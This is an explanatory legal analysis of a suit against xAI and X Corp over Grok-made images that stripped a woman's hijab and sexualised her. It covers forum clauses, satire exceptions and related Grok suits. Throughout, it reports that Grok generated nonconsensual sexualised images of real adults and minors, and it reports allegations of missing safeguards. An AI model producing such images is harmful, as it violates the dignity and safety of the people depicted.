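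Suppose a congresswoman wears the hijab, and a satirist publishes a picture of her without it, with a caption accusing her of changing her principles to suit her audience. The exception should protect the picture, even if it hurts her, because it comments on how she does her job. But a realistic picture presented as a genuine photograph could mislead voters, and she might then have a claim for defamation or false light. A caricature wouldn't meet the requirement of realism in the first place.

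Al-Khatahtbeh is somewhere between these two women. She has sought public office and writes about the hijab, but the strangers don't appear to have been responding to anything she said about it. The companies would probably call an edit that changed only her scarf political comment. The prompts could help her, since a request made alongside demands for sexual pictures looks more like harassment than an argument.

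Julien Odoul's edit of the woman in the pink dress is a harder case. She was a private person, but his caption made a political point. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected a church group that had picketed a soldier's funeral, because its signs addressed public issues. It did so even though the soldier's father had done nothing to enter the debate. An American court might protect Odoul for the same reason. He could have made his point with an invented woman, but judges are reluctant to tell political speakers how to illustrate their opinions.

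A protest against compulsory veiling best tests whether the rule depends on consent. An Iranian woman living abroad might ask Grok to remove the headscarf from an old photograph of her so that she can post it in solidarity with women in Iran. A rule based on consent would allow the edit because the picture is hers and she has agreed to it, whereas a rule protecting the hijab itself would forbid the edit and help enforce the obligation she is protesting against.

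If an activist edits a street photograph taken in Tehran to remove a stranger's veil, the political message is at least as strong as Odoul's, and an American court might protect the picture despite the risk to the woman shown. A lawmaker could reasonably exclude such pictures from the exception when the person is private and identifiable, but that exclusion would be the part of the rule most likely to fail strict scrutiny.

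An injunction makes these distinctions harder to draw. Courts distrust orders that forbid speech in advance, but in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007) the California Supreme Court allowed an order against repeating particular statements found defamatory at trial. An order to delete identified pictures of Al-Khatahtbeh fits that approach. An order making Grok refuse every future request to undress a real person is much broader, and would apparently stop the Iranian woman as well as the strangers who replied to Al-Khatahtbeh. Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers would have a better chance of defending the broader order if it let people edit photographs of themselves.

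## Where the case will be heard, and what other Grok suits have decided

Al-Khatahtbeh filed in California, but a judge in Texas may decide her case. X's terms of service contain a forum clause, which sets where the company and its users must bring disputes. Such clauses are common, and they are legal if the chosen place is reasonable, according to a contract law professor in KERA News' *Want to sue X?* (2024). In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court told judges to enforce a valid clause in nearly every case.

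If the case moves to Texas, Al-Khatahtbeh could lose the basis of her first claim. X's terms apply Texas law to "any dispute that arises between you and us", according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. *Atlantic Marine* also held that when a case moves under a forum clause, the new court doesn't apply the first court's rules on which state's law governs. A Texas judge could therefore decide that section 1708.86, on which the claim is based, doesn't apply. Texas has its own laws on fake intimate images, but her lawyers would have to rewrite the claim to fit them.

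### Which terms could bind her

xAI's own terms are unlikely to bind her. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover "your use of Grok" and treat using the service as agreement, and she says she never had an account.

Even regular users of Grok may not have agreed to those terms. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case in San José, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August 2026 to send a Grok user's lawsuit to Texas. xAI had put notice of its terms in small grey type at the bottom of a black sign-up page, away from the buttons. PPC Land reports that Freeman rejected xAI's description of the notice as a prominent banner. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, calls the design "clearly deficient, but in easily avoidable ways".

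xAI might say that Al-Khatahtbeh used Grok when she reported the images to it, perhaps by replying to its account. That seems weak, because a reply on X wouldn't have shown her xAI's terms.

X's terms are a bigger problem, because she did have an X account. X has changed them several times. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) describes the change of forum from California to Texas, CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compares the next two versions, and X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) summarises the latest.

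| Terms in force | Where disputes go | Other points that could affect her |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2024 | California | |
| From 15 November 2024 | Texas | One year to sue |
| From January 2026 | Texas | Cover "pending and future disputes"; two years to bring state-law claims |
| From 9 October 2026 | Texas, or arbitration if the Texas courts can't be used | Give examples of affiliated companies that the dispute terms cover; add a jury waiver |

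Al-Khatahtbeh posted her selfie while the 2024 terms were in force and sued while the October 2026 terms were. She filed about six weeks before the one-year limit in the 2024 terms would have run out. She has asked for a jury. The jury waiver in the newest terms would matter more in Texas, because California law doesn't let people give up a jury trial by contract before a dispute begins.

A judge may be reluctant to let X change the terms governing a dispute that was already nine months old. Goldman describes an August 2026 decision, *Trimble v. Entrata*, in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the company could change its terms at any time without telling anyone. That decision depended on Maryland law, though, and X does announce its changes. The 2024 terms also required disputes to be heard in Texas, so Al-Khatahtbeh needs an argument against those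 terms too.

Her best argument may be that she never agreed to the 2024 terms. X's *California Terms of Service Report* says the company displayed a banner on its terms pages for a month and notified new and existing users through a prompt in the app. A federal judge in Northern California relied partly on the banner when she enforced the forum clause in *Doe v. X Corp.* in November 2025. X's records may show whether Al-Khatahtbeh saw the prompt and what she clicked. If she joined before November 2024 and a judge held her only to the older terms, their forum clause would place the case in California, where she sued.

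She could also argue that the clause doesn't cover pictures that strangers requested from a chatbot. But the 2026 version covers disputes arising from "any Content (whether your or others' Content)", which seems broad enough to include anything posted on X.

Arguing that Texas is an unreasonable place would be harder still. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that a court should enforce the clause if X can give any plausible reason for it, such as having lawyers nearby. In October 2025 a California judge moved an antitrust case to Texas because the plaintiffs had not shown "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The choice of Fort Worth does look odd, because X has its headquarters in Bastrop, more than 200 miles away. Goldman told KQED that the company was "doing a form of judge shopping". Reed O'Connor, one of the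 few federal judges in Fort Worth, disclosed owning Tesla stock in 2023.

Al-Khatahtbeh would do better to argue that she would lose legal protections if the case were moved. In *Doe 1 v. AOL* (2009), the Ninth Circuit refused to send California consumers to Virginia because they would have lost important protections under California law. She could make the same argument about section 1708.86, but the decision protected California residents, and public accounts of her case don't give her state of residence.

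### Ashley St. Clair's case

Al-Khatahtbeh could face the same setbacks as St. Clair. In January 2026, xAI moved St. Clair's case from New York state court to federal court. A judge refused an emergency order and asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

On 23 June the court enforced the forum clause. PPC Land reports that St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms, so she couldn't make the argument about poor notice that later worked for Skaggs. She petitioned a federal appeals court to step in. In July the trial judge refused to delay the transfer while the petition was pending, because she had not shown that it was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026).

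xAI also sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking its terms by suing in New York. O'Connor has that case. St. Clair's lawyers called it "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, and in August xAI asked the court to keep it alive. Al-Khatahtbeh could face a similar suit from X Corp., since she had an account with X. Even a weak countersuit would mean paying lawyers in two states, which could put off a plaintiff with less money than St. Clair.

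### The San José class action

The proposed class action in San José has gone much better for the plaintiffs. It began on 23 January with one South Carolina woman and now has four plaintiffs, including a man. KQED describes the three who use X:

- The South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photo on 2 January and found Grok's altered version the next day.
- An Ohio woman posted a photo on 1 January and says Grok posted at least six altered versions over the next two days.
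- A New Jersey man posted a shirtless photo on 4 January and found two altered images the next day.

The fourth plaintiff isn't alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, and those pictures did not appear on X.

In May xAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs use their real names. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused on 30 July because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. He later rejected xAI's attempt to overturn the order.

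xAI relied on X's terms to move the case to Texas, even though X Corp. wasn't a defendant. It said the three X users had each clicked "Got it" on two update notices and kept using their accounts, and that three judges in the district had already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that xAI hadn't produced screenshots of the sign-up screens or shown which plaintiff had seen which one. They added that X had changed its terms during the lawsuit. The New Jersey man had opened his account in March 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later versions.

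xAI also wanted to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. Police had arrested the fourth plaintiff's father on charges involving child sexual abuse material.

On 28 September Pitts refused both requests. Law360's summary of the ruling doesn't report which arguments persuaded him. The evidence about notice is a likely reason he refused the transfer, because it is the clearest difference between these plaintiffs and St. Clair. It may also have mattered that the fourth plaintiff didn't use X. X's terms could hardly bind that plaintiff, and moving only the other three would have split the case.

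### Which case hers resembles

The facts of Al-Khatahtbeh's case are very close to those of the San José class action. She and the Ohio woman posted their photos on the same day, strangers used Grok to alter both, and both women reported the results to X. The court also has less reason to pause her case, since the public accounts mention a police report but no arrest.

Al-Khatahtbeh is also like the class action plaintiffs if she disputes having seen the terms. Her complaint denies that she accepted xAI's terms, but that doesn't settle whether she accepted X's. The class action ruling will help her much less if her lawyers concede that she did, as St. Clair's side conceded that St. Clair had seen the terms.

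The main difference is that she is also suing X Corp., the company whose terms contain the clause. The closest precedent for that part of her case is *Doe v. X Corp.*, which was transferred to Texas. Another Northern California judge followed it in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), although Trupia hadn't opposed the transfer.

Suing X Corp. could also make it easier for xAI to use X's terms. In *Manetti-Farrow v. Gucci America* (1988), the Ninth Circuit let companies rely on the forum clause of a contract they hadn't signed, because their conduct was closely related to the contract. Al-Khatahtbeh's allegation that X Corp. built Grok into its network could help xAI make the same argument, because it ties her claims against xAI more closely to her agreement with X.

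A judge could send the claims against X Corp. to Texas and keep the rest. Al-Khatahtbeh would then have to prove much the same facts twice, and the defendant in each court could blame the absent one. Judges usually try to avoid this, so the whole case will probably stay together. She could lower the risk of a transfer by dropping X Corp., but she would give up her most direct claim over how the network handled her reports.

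### The other American suits

The table compares the main American suits against xAI and related companies by people in Grok's pictures and by states.

| Suit | Who is suing | Main legal theory | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Clair | One woman, under her own name | Defective design | Ordered to Texas in June; appeal petition pending in July |
| San José class action | Three women and a man, under pseudonyms | xAI left out standard safeguards and profited from the results | Going ahead in California |
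| Minors' class action | Three Tennessee teenagers, later joined by a Wyoming woman | Child abuse material, trafficking, defective design and negligence | Amended complaint in August |
| Virginia and Oregon | Two state attorneys general | The companies misled consumers about safeguards | Filed on 23 November |
| Al-Khatahtbeh | One woman, under her own name | Intimate images, defective design and negligence | Filed on 18 November |

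The City of Baltimore has also sued. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk and xAI Literally Chose to Profit From Predators' Appetite* (2026) reported another suit in late August over child abuse images shared on X.

The San José plaintiffs put unusual emphasis on xAI's financial motive. Their original complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), describes the two weeks in which every X user could edit images as a "free trial" for the paid version. If they can prove that xAI saw it that way, the evidence would help Al-Khatahtbeh show malice.

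The Tennessee teenagers filed on 16 March, also in San José. Their complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), lists 13 claims. Three rely on a federal law that lets victims of child sexual abuse material sue, and an adult pictured as an adult can't use that law. Another claim is that xAI profited from sex trafficking. That claim may get around Section 230, because Congress exempted some trafficking claims in 2018.

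Five of the teenagers' other claims closely resemble some of Al-Khatahtbeh's seven: defective design, negligent design, negligent undertaking, and negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress. A ruling on any of these would help predict how hers will fare, though a judge may be more willing to find that a company owed a duty to children.

The Wyoming woman, who joined in August, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to turn a childhood photograph into more than 7,000 abusive images, according to *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026). The amended complaint also alleges that xAI's report to the national clearing house left out information that could have helped investigators identify the user. If so, the 73,000 reports that xAI has cited in its own favour are weaker evidence for it than their number suggests.

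Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits five days after Al-Khatahtbeh sued, with Oregon's in a state court in Portland. IBTimes' *Elon Musk's SpaceX Hit With Lawsuits In Two States* (2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of putting growth ahead of safety and misleading consumers about their safeguards. X says its policies forbid such content. The states have two advantages that Al-Khatahtbeh lacks. They never agreed to X's terms, so the forum clause doesn't bind them, and their claim that the companies misled consumers concerns the companies' own words, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

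Virginia has sued X Corp., SpaceX and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Those two appear to be xAI companies under a new name. Al-Khatahtbeh used the older names in her suit. If they are out of date, her lawyers can normally correct them without starting a new case.

### What her case adds

Another adult, St. Clair, sued over Grok's pictures under her own name ten months before Al-Khatahtbeh did. But St. Clair's dispute with the company is partly personal, because she has a child with Musk, whereas Al-Khatahtbeh has no known connection to him. Because she used her own name, Al-Khatahtbeh avoids the long argument over anonymity in the class action and can talk openly about what happened, but she gives up the protection that Pitts thought the other plaintiffs reasonably needed.

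An earlier Grok suit also involved religion. Fortune (2026) reports that St. Clair, who is Jewish, alleges that Grok added an insult to a sexualised picture of her by covering her bikini with swastikas. Al-Khatahtbeh's case adds the removal of her hijab, so a court may have to decide whether a picture can cause serious harm by uncovering only her hair.

Both class actions originally named only xAI companies. Al-Khatahtbeh also sued X Corp., which lets her ask what the network did after she reported the images, a question that might never come up in a suit against xAI alone. But X Corp. has stronger arguments than xAI on both Section 230 and the forum clause. Suing only xAI may have been the better tactic, but the order she wants would be much less useful if it didn't bind the company that controls the posts.

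### Rulings on the merits

No American court is known to have decided whether xAI is liable to a person shown in one of Grok's pictures. The rulings in the private suits so far concern names, timing, emergency relief and where the cases will be heard. A decision to keep a case in California is not a finding that xAI did anything wrong.

PPC Land reports that the Amsterdam District Court went further in March 2026, issuing an injunction against nonconsensual nude images generated by Grok, with daily fines for noncompliance. The injunction resembles the order Al-Khatahtbeh wants, but it has no force in California.

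In the nearest American ruling on liability, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a proposed class action against X Corp. in February 2026. The case didn't involve Grok; the plaintiff sells content on OnlyFans, and someone had shared his photos on X. According to *X Corp. Beats OnlyFans Creator's Revenge Porn Suit* (Varona, 2026), the law allowed damages only if fraud or misrepresentation had "produced" the photos, and the judge found that it had not. Section 1708.86 has no such requirement, so the decision has little bearing on Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim.

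### The likely next steps

Once Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers formally deliver the complaint, the companies will probably ask for a transfer to Texas, a dismissal, or both. A judge would normally decide on the transfer first, since it determines who hears the rest of the case. In *Skaggs*, the transfer decision came 12 weeks after xAI's request. At that pace, a request made at the start of January 2027 would be decided in late March. If the judge refuses the transfer, X Corp. could try to invoke the arbitration clause in its October terms.

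A motion to dismiss would probably rely on Section 230, the narrow definition of sexually explicit material and the lack of physical injury. The judge could dismiss some claims and let others continue. If any survive, discovery should produce the original prompts, the finished pictures and X's records of who could see them. Many cases settle around this point because both sides can estimate their chances.

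Her case may also go to Pitts, the judge in the class action. Under the district's rules, lawyers must tell the court about cases that overlap substantially, and the judge with the earliest case usually decides whether to take the others. Pitts has had the class action since January, well before the teenagers or Al-Khatahtbeh sued. Being assigned to him would probably help her, since he has already refused to send similar claims to Texas.

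Sharing a judge wouldn't merge the lawsuits, and Al-Khatahtbeh would keep her own lawyer and claims. But the San José plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class. If Pitts approves one that covers women whose photographs Grok sexualised on X, Al-Khatahtbeh would probably belong to it and have to opt out to pursue damages separately.
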